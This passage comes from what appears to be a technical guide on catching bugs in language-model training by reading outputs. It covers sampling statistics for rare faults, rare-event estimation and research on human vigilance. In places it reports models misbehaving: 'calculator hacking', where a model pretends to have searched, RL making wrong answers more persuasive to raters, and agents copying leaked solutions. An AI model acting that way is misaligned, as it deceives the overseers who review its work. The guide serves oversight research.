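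The example works only if the engineer sorts by the number that the update uses. If the screen shows the grader's score from before the sign changed, the order will look sensible. Karpathy inspects data at the last step before the network for the same reason. It also helps to display the parts of the reward separately. In the logs that Huang and colleagues published, the reward model's score appears at the end of the summary and the KL penalty appears token by token, so a reader can check each for a wrong sign.

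Sorting all of a run's outputs by reward may put answers to easy questions at the top and answers to hard ones at the bottom. If the training program samples several rollouts per prompt, comparing the highest-reward and lowest-reward answers to the same prompt avoids this problem.

Sorting is less useful when the highest-reward outputs look right, as they would with the answer key that had lost its minus signs. It helps the reader find suspicious outputs, but the reader still has to recognize what is wrong with them.

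High rewards can also be a sign of a problem when the code is correct. Huang and colleagues trained several small models to summarize Reddit posts, and two of the runs got unusually high rewards even after the KL penalty. Yet GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose the summaries from those runs over human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. The researchers read some samples and found whole sentences with no spaces between the words.

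### What the reader should see

Chat windows and log viewers often hide the special tokens that mark the end of a text, the start of a user's turn or padding. To find bugs, the reader needs the raw text with these tokens visible.

The end marker is a good example. In the setup that Huang and colleagues describe, the reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at that token, and its values at other tokens are almost always negative. If a summary lacks the marker, the training program substitutes a fixed score of −1. A summary that reached the length limit at the end of a sentence would look complete in an ordinary viewer, and a reader could not explain its low reward without seeing that the marker was missing. The prompt's tokens should be visible too, because a missing instruction can explain an answer that otherwise looks like a failure to follow instructions.

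When comparing two checkpoints, the reader should see a prompt and one answer from each checkpoint, with the labels removed and the left-right order shuffled for each pair. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend both random order and hidden labels, because people who know which system wrote a text may judge it differently. An engineer who has spent a week on the new checkpoint, for example, has reason to want it to be better. The rewards should also stay hidden until the reader has recorded a judgment. They can then be revealed and compared with that judgment, so the same reading also checks the reward.

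### Notes first, categories afterwards

After reading 50 outputs, few people can remember whether they saw an odd ending three times or eight. Husain and Shankar teach a way of keeping track that comes from qualitative social research. The reader first writes free notes on each output (open coding), then groups the notes into categories and counts them (axial coding). Their guide *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025) advises noting the first failure in each record, because later ones may follow from it. For example, if a software package failed to install at the start of a programming task, everything strange in the next 40 commands may be an attempt to work around it.

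Categories written before anyone reads the outputs include only the faults that someone expected. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the scoring rubric before looking at any data. When the reader needs to give a verdict, Husain and Shankar prefer pass or fail to a scale from 1 to 5, on which people tend to choose the middle.

A note should describe the text without naming a cause because, as Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out, the output alone doesn't reliably show how an error came about. For example, "the final answer has no minus sign" is more useful than "weak at algebra," which is a guess. In the case of the faulty answer key, engineers who relied on that guess would try to fix the model when they should be fixing the data.

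Each note should also include the output's prompt, environment, checkpoint and reward. Suppose a reader of 50 outputs has written remarks such as "stops mid-sentence" and "cut off after 'because'" about nine of them. These remarks all belong in one category, outputs that end early. If all nine outputs come from the same environment, the most likely explanation is a wrong length limit there, which an engineer can check in a minute.

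Language models now do part of this work. In July 2025 Husain and Shankar's rule of thumb was to review at least 100 traces, their term for complete records of a session. Their *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026) still suggests a pool of about 100, but asks the person to annotate only the first 30 alone, because early AI suggestions can bias the person's judgment. An AI agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. People also need to check how models group failures. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of a model that files complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, which hides that many users find the product slow.

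This division of labor saves reading, but it skews the counts. An agent that looks for more examples of known failures will find them, so those failures become overrepresented. Engineers can still use the counts to understand a fault and collect test cases, but they can't use them to estimate how common it is.

Husain and Shankar suggest reading outputs until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure. This is reasonable for common faults, but a fault that affects one output in 1,000 will be absent from about nine in ten random samples of 100, so a reader can follow the rule and still miss it.

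## How many outputs must be read to find a rare fault

How likely a random sample is to contain a fault depends on the fault's prevalence and the size of the sample. If a share $p$ of all outputs is faulty, a random output is sound with probability $1-p$. If the outputs are independent of one another, all $n$ of them are sound with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one shows the fault is therefore

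$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For this chance to reach 95 percent, $(1-p)^n$ has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much reading.

| Prevalence | Readings for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | Time at two minutes each |
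|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

The last row is about six months of full-time work, and it assumes two minutes per output, which is reasonable only for a chat answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical rollout by a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each rollout takes 20 minutes to read, even a fault that occurs in 1 percent of them takes about 100 hours to find.

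Faults that worry developers can be rarer still. The same OpenAI researchers had an LLM judge label samples of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 answers, the judge found about 110 that broke the rules on sexual content and about 4 that broke the rules on self-harm. It also found 35 cases of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example, a person would have to read about 2,700 answers for the sexual content, 8,500 for the calculator hacking and 81,000 for the self-harm. Not all of this misbehavior comes from objective bugs, but the rates give an idea of how rare the faults left in a finished model can be.

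### What a clean sample proves

The same formula also works backwards. If a reader finds no faults in $n$ outputs, the highest prevalence that is still plausible is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, or about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean outputs, the fault could still affect up to 1 percent of all outputs, which for a product that gives a million answers a day means up to 10,000 bad ones. In a mixed batch of 50 with only 20 random outputs, the bound rests on those 20 and is about 14 percent. (At such small numbers the rule of three is slightly too high, at 15.)

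The 95 percent means that if the fault were more common than the bound, fewer than one sample in 20 would be clean. This applies to each fault separately. If ten unrelated faults each occur at exactly the bound rate, a sample has about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one of them.

The bound also covers only the kind of output the reader sampled. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's behavior by having it answer real conversations recorded with an older model, and they fixed the forecasts before looking at its behavior in production. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the rate in production was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated setup and the real one. A reader who used the forecast to plan a sample would have expected to read about 20 times as many outputs as real traffic required. More dangerously, a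 clean sample from the simulation would have made the fault look far rarer than it was.

### Faults that the reader overlooks

The figures in the table hold only if the reader recognizes every faulty output. If the reader notices only a share $s$ of them, each reading finds a fault with probability $ps$, and the number of readings needed rises to about $3/(ps)$. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a reader who notices half of the faulty outputs needs about 600 readings instead of 300. The bound after a clean sample also weakens, from $3/n$ to $3/(ns)$. A realistic value for $s$ can come only from experiments on readers.

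This correction may be too optimistic, because it counts every output as a fresh chance to notice the fault. Often the reader either knows what to look for or doesn't. Someone who never checks the signs in a calculation will overlook a dropped minus sign in the 3,000th output just as in the first. If there is a 50 percent chance that a reader can recognize a given fault, the chance of detection never rises above 50 percent, however long that person reads. A second reader with different expertise would then help more than extra hours from the first.

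### Outputs that fail together

The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, and in reinforcement learning they often aren't. A broken grader or a leaked solution tends to affect many rollouts from the same environment. Rollouts from the same prompt are usually even more alike.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if two outputs from one environment are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if each environment's outputs are either all faulty or all sound. When a reader takes $m$ outputs from each environment, the sample is worth the number of readings divided by the design effect,

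$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Suppose the reader opens 20 outputs from each of 150 environments and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.5 = 10.5$, so the 3,000 readings are equivalent to about 286 independent ones. If all 3,000 outputs are clean, the upper bound on prevalence is about 1 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent it would be if the readings were independent.

The design effect measures the loss of precision in an estimate of prevalence, but it can also be a good guide to detection. Suppose 2 percent of a large collection of environments are broken, and half of the outputs from a broken environment are faulty. The overall prevalence is then 1 percent, and $\rho$ is very close to 0.5. Anyone who reads 20 outputs from a broken environment will almost certainly see the fault, so the reader misses it only if none of the 150 sampled environments is broken. The probability of that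 is $0.98^{150}$, or 4.8 percent, which is about the same as the probability of missing the fault in 300 independent readings.

The remedy is to read fewer outputs from each environment and cover more environments. Two outputs from each of 1,500 environments have a design effect of 1.5, so the same 3,000 readings give as much information as 2,000 independent ones. When a run has few enough environments, the reader can sample outputs from all of them.

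### When a bug sits in one environment

The hundreds of environment fixes in the *Avalon-M1* run suggest that faults limited to one environment are common. The gain from reading a fixed number of outputs per environment depends on the size of the broken environment. The table below shows how many outputs must be read for at least a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault in a hypothetical run with 100 environments, only one of which is broken.

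| Broken environment's share of all rollouts | Faulty share of its rollouts | Readings at random | Readings with equal numbers per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 | 500 |
| 50% | 2% | 299 | 14,900 |

If the broken environment is of average size, reading equal numbers of outputs from each environment helps only by ensuring that some of its outputs are read. The savings are large when it is much smaller than average, because random sampling then rarely reaches it. In the last row, equal sampling does worse than random sampling, because the broken environment supplies half of the run's rollouts but only one in 100 of the outputs read.

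A sensible compromise is to read one output from every environment and draw the rest at random. If the reader takes 100 outputs the first way and 300 at random, they are certain to see the fault in the first two cases and have a 95 percent chance of seeing it in the last. In the third case the chance is about 57 percent, compared with 18 percent for 400 random readings.

### One sighting is often not enough

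A reader who sees one strange answer may reasonably attribute it to chance, since models sometimes write strange things even when there is no bug. After three similar answers, most people would suspect a common cause.

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least three faulty outputs, the chances of seeing none, one or two must add up to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} + \binom{n}{2}p^2(1-p)^{n-2} = 0.05.$$

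For small $p$ the solution is about $6.3/p$, a little more than twice the number needed for one sighting. At a prevalence of 1 percent, it is 628 readings. The 299 readings that give a 95 percent chance of at least one sighting give only a 58 percent chance of at least three.

After seeing a fault once, a reader can avoid much of this extra work by searching for similar outputs. For instance, if an answer ends in the middle of a word, a short script can count how many others do the same. But this works only if the reader thinks the first case is worth following up and a program can recognize the fault.

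Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard when they checked whether GPT-5.4 had developed any misbehavior that nobody had yet named. They required ten sightings of each new type. They allowed for up to ten types and accepted a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, or 0.5 percent for each. To be 99.5 percent sure of at least ten sightings, an auditor needs a sample large enough to contain 20 on average. Their sample had about 700,000 items, so the rarest type they could expect to catch had a prevalence of 0.00286 percent, or about one in 35,000.

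They found no new type, but their conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit recognizes every type that appears at least ten times. Their one piece of evidence for this is that when they later ran the audit on a simulation of the earlier model GPT-5.1, it picked up calculator hacking, which was new with that model. They call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was fairly common. The audit was automated, and a person would have needed more than 23,000 hours to read the same sample. Filtering with an LLM judge can make the reading manageable, but the judge's recall then becomes another $s$ in the formula.

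### Estimating rates too low to sample

Williams and colleagues point out that even an automated simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such rates from far fewer samples.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early study of how often a small language model would choose a particular token as its next word when the input is a random string from a precisely defined distribution. To learn the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times per distribution. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

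Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws from a changed distribution $q$ that makes the rare event more common. Each hit then counts for less, according to how much more likely $q$ made that input than the original distribution $p$ did:

$$\Pr(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right].$$

Suppose an event normally occurs once in 100,000 samples, but the changed distribution produces it one time in ten. If every hit gets a weight of 1/10,000, then 1,000 samples give about 100 hits, and $100 \times 0.0001 / 1{,}000$ recovers the true rate. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely.

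Other methods try to avoid searching for examples. One splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different samples, so that $n$ real samples yield $n^2$ artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling did better than these methods, but both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

That ranking needs some caution. Methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the scoring rule couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody has those true rates in real use. They report that importance sampling often finds no example at all for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. For a safety team, an overestimate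 may be the better error, since it leads to a needless investigation rather than a missed fault.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction computed from safe and unsafe examples. They then sampled from a blend of the two versions and weighted the samples to correct for the blending. With 500 samples they could estimate rates near one in 10,000, and overall they matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can fail if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that matters in the original. A few samples then get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains.

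Angell and colleagues also show why one answer per prompt can mislead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It complied with 1.6 percent of them when they took only its most likely answer, but with 74 percent at least once when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that prompts differ in how likely they are to cause a failure. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer shows a given behavior. If prompt $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure is

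$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the detection formula with a separate $p$ for every prompt. A few dangerous prompts often account for much of the risk, so the forecast concentrates on them.

The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest score in a set often grows linearly with the logarithm of the set's size. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to predict the highest score in a larger set. In an invented example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 percent. On this line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability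 of about 13 percent.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The forecasts are useful, but they depend heavily on which prompts land in the top ten, and they assume that later prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a widely used model may answer billions of prompts.

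### Bugs that nobody has described

All of these methods require a test that decides whether an output shows the behavior. Wu and Hilton need a token, Angell and colleagues need a judge and examples of the harm, and Jones and colleagues need a behavior they can score. These methods can therefore help a team that has already found a bug, for instance by checking whether a fix has made it rare, but they won't reveal that the answer key has lost its minus signs if nobody has thought to check for that.

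A broader test could help in principle. Wu and Hilton suggest asking another language model whether a piece of code contains any bugs and counting a yes as the event. A team could similarly ask whether anything looks wrong with an output. But for very rare faults, the judge would have to be extremely accurate. If a fault affects one output in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one sound output in 1,000, then even if the judge catches every fault, only about 1 percent of the flagged outputs are faulty, and the method mostly estimates the judge's error rate.

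General measurements that need no judge are more promising. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) scores answers by their length or by how much they repeat themselves. The method tries random prompts, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes small changes to them. It repeats the selection and changes until the scores reach the level of interest. The estimated rate is the product of the shares that passed each stage. For example, if a tenth pass each of three stages and a fifth of the final set exceeds the limit, the rate is $0.1^3 \times 0.2$, or one in 5,000. In the paper's experiments, as few as 200 evaluations were enough for an estimate.

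Excessive length and repetition are common symptoms of objective bugs, as with the missing end marker and the repeated critiques, so this approach could reveal a bug that nobody had predicted. However, the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting rates are not estimates of how often users would see the behavior. The method also finds only faults that change the chosen measurement. Measuring length or repetition would not reveal a missing minus sign, for example.

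## How reliably people notice faults

The number of outputs a person has to read depends on the reader's recall, the share of faulty outputs that the reader notices. The best measurements of recall come from research on people who search X-rays, luggage and radar screens for something rare. Even capable, motivated people miss targets in plain view, and they miss a larger share as the targets become rarer.

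### Rare faults are easier to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people whether displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs contained a tool. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only one display in 100 did. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

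Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers, and none reported recognizing an inserted case. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected to see some.

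The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be hard to run, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer.

People can get much worse at spotting targets when the targets are rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game about baggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players spotted them in only 27 percent of cases.

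| Searchers | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers looking for tools | 7% (half of displays) | 30% (1 in 100) | Wolfe and colleagues |
| Radiologists looking for cancer | 12% (half of cases) | 30% (about 1 in 100) | Evans and colleagues |
| Players of a phone game | 8% (items above 1%) | 73% (items below 0.15%) | Association for Psychological Science |

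GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was rarer than the 0.15 percent limit in the last row.

### Reluctance or inattention

A reader can miss a fault because it looks like sound text, or because the reader sees something odd and lets it pass. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgments, separates these two causes. If $H$ is the share of faulty items that a reader flags and $F$ the share of sound items the reader flags by mistake, then

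$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the reader tells faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, $c$, rises as the reader demands more evidence before reporting a fault.

The radiologists flagged 70 percent of the inserted cancers and 20 percent of the inserted healthy cases in the clinic, compared with 88 and 27 percent in the laboratory. These rates give a criterion of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which means the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (1.37 versus 1.79), but with only 50 cancers that difference could easily be chance.

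*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, so the true average shift may be smaller.

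If reluctance to report causes most of the misses, readers should catch more faults when they write down every doubtful output instead of only the clear faults. They will also raise more false alarms.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame inattention instead in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people. Inattention is hard to distinguish from caution. Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of research on attention, that someone who stops paying attention reports fewer real targets and fewer false ones, much like a more cautious observer. The cause matters because asking readers to note doubtful cases won't help if they aren't paying attention.

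Conspicuous faults may not become easier to miss when they are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. A reader is unlikely to overlook an obscene continuation of an innocent sentence, however rare such continuations are.

### Attention during a long session

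In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply during the first half hour and more slowly after that. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* says the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15. Someone who spends two minutes on each output reads only seven or eight in those 15 minutes. These are group averages, and individuals rarely follow such a smooth curve.

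The decline may be weaker for reading, because text stays on the screen instead of vanishing in a moment like a double jump. Klein and Feltmate report the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection does not decline when the signal remains in view. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time.

A 1995 meta-analysis that Klein and Feltmate describe is less reassuring. Sensitivity fell over the session in the vast majority of its 138 experimental conditions. But only four of those conditions combined letters, digits or other symbols with a slow pace, and in this field 15 items a minute can count as slow. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence about someone reading one page every two minutes.

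### How far the findings apply to text

None of these experiments used language model outputs. The low-prevalence effect probably applies to them better than the decline over time does, because the mammograms, like text, stayed in view until the reader moved on. People also miss obvious typos when proofreading their own papers, even without time pressure.

Finding an unknown bug in model outputs is harder than finding the target in a search experiment, where people know they are looking for a tool or a letter T. Someone who doesn't know what the bug looks like may not recognize it even after looking straight at it.

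Laboratory results may exaggerate readers' reluctance to report faults, because someone reading rollouts rarely gets any feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which encourages people to expect nothing.

Without feedback, people can widen a category to include borderline cases as its members become rarer, as they did in classification experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe. For example, if a bug fix reduces the number of flattering answers, a reader counting them may start to count ordinary politeness as flattery, which would make the fix look less effective than it was. A written definition with a few borderline examples should limit this drift.

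It is therefore reasonable to plan on readers noticing 70 percent of the faults in what they read, but this figure is not a measurement of how well people read model outputs. If the figure is right, finding a fault that occurs in 1 percent of outputs with 95 percent confidence takes about 430 readings, compared with 299 if readers noticed every fault.

### Raters who take shortcuts

OpenAI's 2019 summarization work gives more direct evidence of how paid raters judge text. In its final evaluation, three raters compared summaries from two sources for each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. Ziegler and colleagues report that raters preferred a text's first three sentences, copied unchanged, to a human-written summary for 97 percent of Reddit posts and 89 percent of news articles. Raters also preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts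 and 84 percent of news articles. That model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles.

OpenAI's researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. OpenAI attributes the raters' disagreement to their wish to work quickly. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a rater can select a copied summary without checking its claims.

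The shortcut did favor accurate summaries. The authors checked 30 summaries per dataset and found the copying model accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19. Its errors often came from swapping names or combining sentences wrongly. But an accurate summary can still leave out the point, and the raters chose summaries without regard to that.

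Adding raters doesn't correct a shortcut they share. If each of three raters independently chooses the copied summary 80 percent of the time, a majority will choose it about 90 percent of the time, so the vote looks more decisive even though nobody has read more carefully.

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often two people picked the same text as the best of four:

| Who made the choice | Happiest continuation | Best Reddit summary |
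|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |

The margins of error are 2 points for pairs of raters and 5 points for the other pairs of people. On summaries, raters agreed with one another more often than with the authors, as we would expect if the raters were using the same shortcut. High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they are judging what the developers care about.

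Even Ziegler and colleagues, who tried to apply the same standard, disagreed with each other nearly four times in ten when choosing the best of four texts. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the texts came from one model and could be very similar. People may agree much better on whether a text has a serious fault than on which of four flawed texts is best. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two readers who name different problems may still accept each other's descriptions. This would also let raters report bugs that the developers didn't ask about.

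### Outputs that persuade the reader

When a model is trained on human ratings, an answer can earn a high reward by being right or by being wrong in a way the rater doesn't notice. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose ratings trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting the quirks of their judgments.

This can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are wrong and readers notice 80 percent of the errors. They will report an error rate of 16 percent. If training then makes the errors more plausible but no less frequent, and readers notice only 40 percent of them, the reported rate falls to 8 percent while the true rate is still 20 percent.

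Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning can make wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. An objective bug that leaves human approval in the reward could have the same effect, because training would then select for faults that readers miss. The remedy is to check a sample of answers against something the model's style can't influence, such as the source article, a calculation or a test program.

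Plausible errors also occur without this kind of selection. For example, a reader who doesn't open the source article is unlikely to notice a swapped name in a summary.

### Changes too gradual to notice

Some changes are hard to see because every output is acceptable on its own. Suppose a model's answers grow by 3 percent from one checkpoint to the next, and a reader notices a difference in length only when it exceeds 10 percent. A reader who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one will never notice the growth, even though after 30 checkpoints the answers are 2.4 times as long as at the start. A reader who compares each checkpoint with the first will notice it after four checkpoints.

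Readers also adjust their idea of what is normal. In an early version of their setup, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to score texts from 1 to 10. The scores drifted during training as raters got used to the changing model's texts, so a model could get worse and keep the same average score. For the same reason, the engineer who knows the model best from reading samples at every checkpoint may be the last person on the team to notice a new pattern in its output.

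### Long transcripts and specialist work

Long agent transcripts make these problems worse, because a fault can be rare within a single rollout. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to complete a programming task and copies a leaked solution in one of them. Even if this happens in every rollout, a reader has to find one step in 300. At 20 seconds a step, reading the transcript takes 100 minutes, much longer than it usually takes for attention to decline in watch-keeping experiments. A reader who skims to save time may miss the step where the agent copied the solution.

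Readers without the right expertise can miss faults in specialist work. Someone who can't follow a proof, for example, can check whether it looks complete, but not whether a step in the middle is valid. Even a specialist may need hours to confirm a result that the model produced in minutes. Teams can limit the work by having readers check only selected steps in full, but finding no errors in those steps is weak evidence that the others are correct.

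### Shorter sessions and fresh readers

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for declining attention. Klein and Feltmate report that in Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues add that people do better when they control the pace.

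It is sensible to read for about 30 minutes and then hand over to a colleague, though the evidence for this schedule is indirect because it comes from people watching signals rather than reading text. Rotation also helps reveal gradual change, because someone who hasn't seen the recent checkpoints hasn't adapted to them. But that person needs samples from the starting model to know what has changed.

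Shorter sessions don't make faults more common, and the low-prevalence effect has been hard to reduce. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including forcing people to wait before answering, recording them on video, and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Studies disagree on whether having two people search the same display reduces the effect.

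The effect did disappear when researchers asked people to select the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But it returned when people then had to decide whether the selected item really was a target. A team could ask a reader to choose the strangest output in every batch of ten. This would keep the reader looking, but someone else should probably decide whether the chosen output is faulty.

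### Planting faults to measure recall

A team can estimate its readers' recall by planting faults, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. For example, it might take correct mathematics answers from the current checkpoint, remove a minus sign from each, and mix them into the readers' normal batches. The share of planted faults that readers report is an estimate of their recall for that kind of fault. The readers should know that the team plants faults, but not which outputs it altered. The team must remove the planted outputs before estimating how common real faults are.

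The estimate is imprecise unless there are many planted faults. The radiologists found 35 of the 50 inserted cancers, which gives a recall of 70 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 81 percent. If they had found 14 of 20, the recall would be the same, but the interval would be about 48 to 85 percent.

When a small batch contains many planted faults, readers notice that faults have become common and look harder. The same radiologists would have seemed much more reliable if Evans and colleagues had measured their recall only in the laboratory. But planting 50 faults at a rate of one per 100 outputs requires 5,000 readings, or about 167 hours at two minutes each. Most teams will have to plant faults at a higher rate and treat the result as an upper limit on recall for rare faults.

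Planted targets can also improve performance. Airport security services in many countries add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and tell screeners immediately when they spot one. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students looked for a T among L-shaped figures in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these scattered through the task, and all 50 contained a T. The others saw them grouped in the middle, and half contained a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare.

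A second experiment, with two kinds of target, found that the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. Planting missing minus signs may therefore teach readers to look for minus signs without helping them notice an unfamiliar bug. Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several methods tested in an earlier study, only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

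Scale AI checked the raters in OpenAI's project in a related way. It mixed in examples on which several trusted raters had agreed, and removed raters who did badly on them. These examples came from the starting model, so as training changed the model's writing, it became possible to tell them from the real work. They also tested agreement with other raters, so someone using a common shortcut could pass. Planting faults in fresh outputs avoids both problems, because the text matches the current model and the team knows exactly what is wrong.

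### Comparisons and expert readers

Readers can compare new outputs with samples from a fixed checkpoint to deal with shifting standards. Ziegler and colleagues switched from scores to comparisons partly because people found it hard to score consistently. To check progress, they compared outputs with those of the starting model throughout training. Such comparisons don't help if both texts contain the fault or if readers prefer the faulty one, even when readers don't know which model wrote which text.

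Expert readers help most when faults are hard to recognize. The authors' higher agreement with one another suggests that people who understand the purpose of a task judge it more consistently. But expertise helps little when faults are rare. The radiologists who missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers had 5 to 30 years of experience. It is therefore better to give experts outputs already flagged as suspicious, where faults are more common, than to have them read thousands of random ones.

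## Comparing the outputs of two checkpoints statistically

Some objective bugs change only how often a model does something, such as opening 7 replies in 100 with a compliment instead of 4. Counting the behavior in each checkpoint's outputs can reveal such a change, but if the behavior is rare, this requires a very large number of outputs.

### Counting one word

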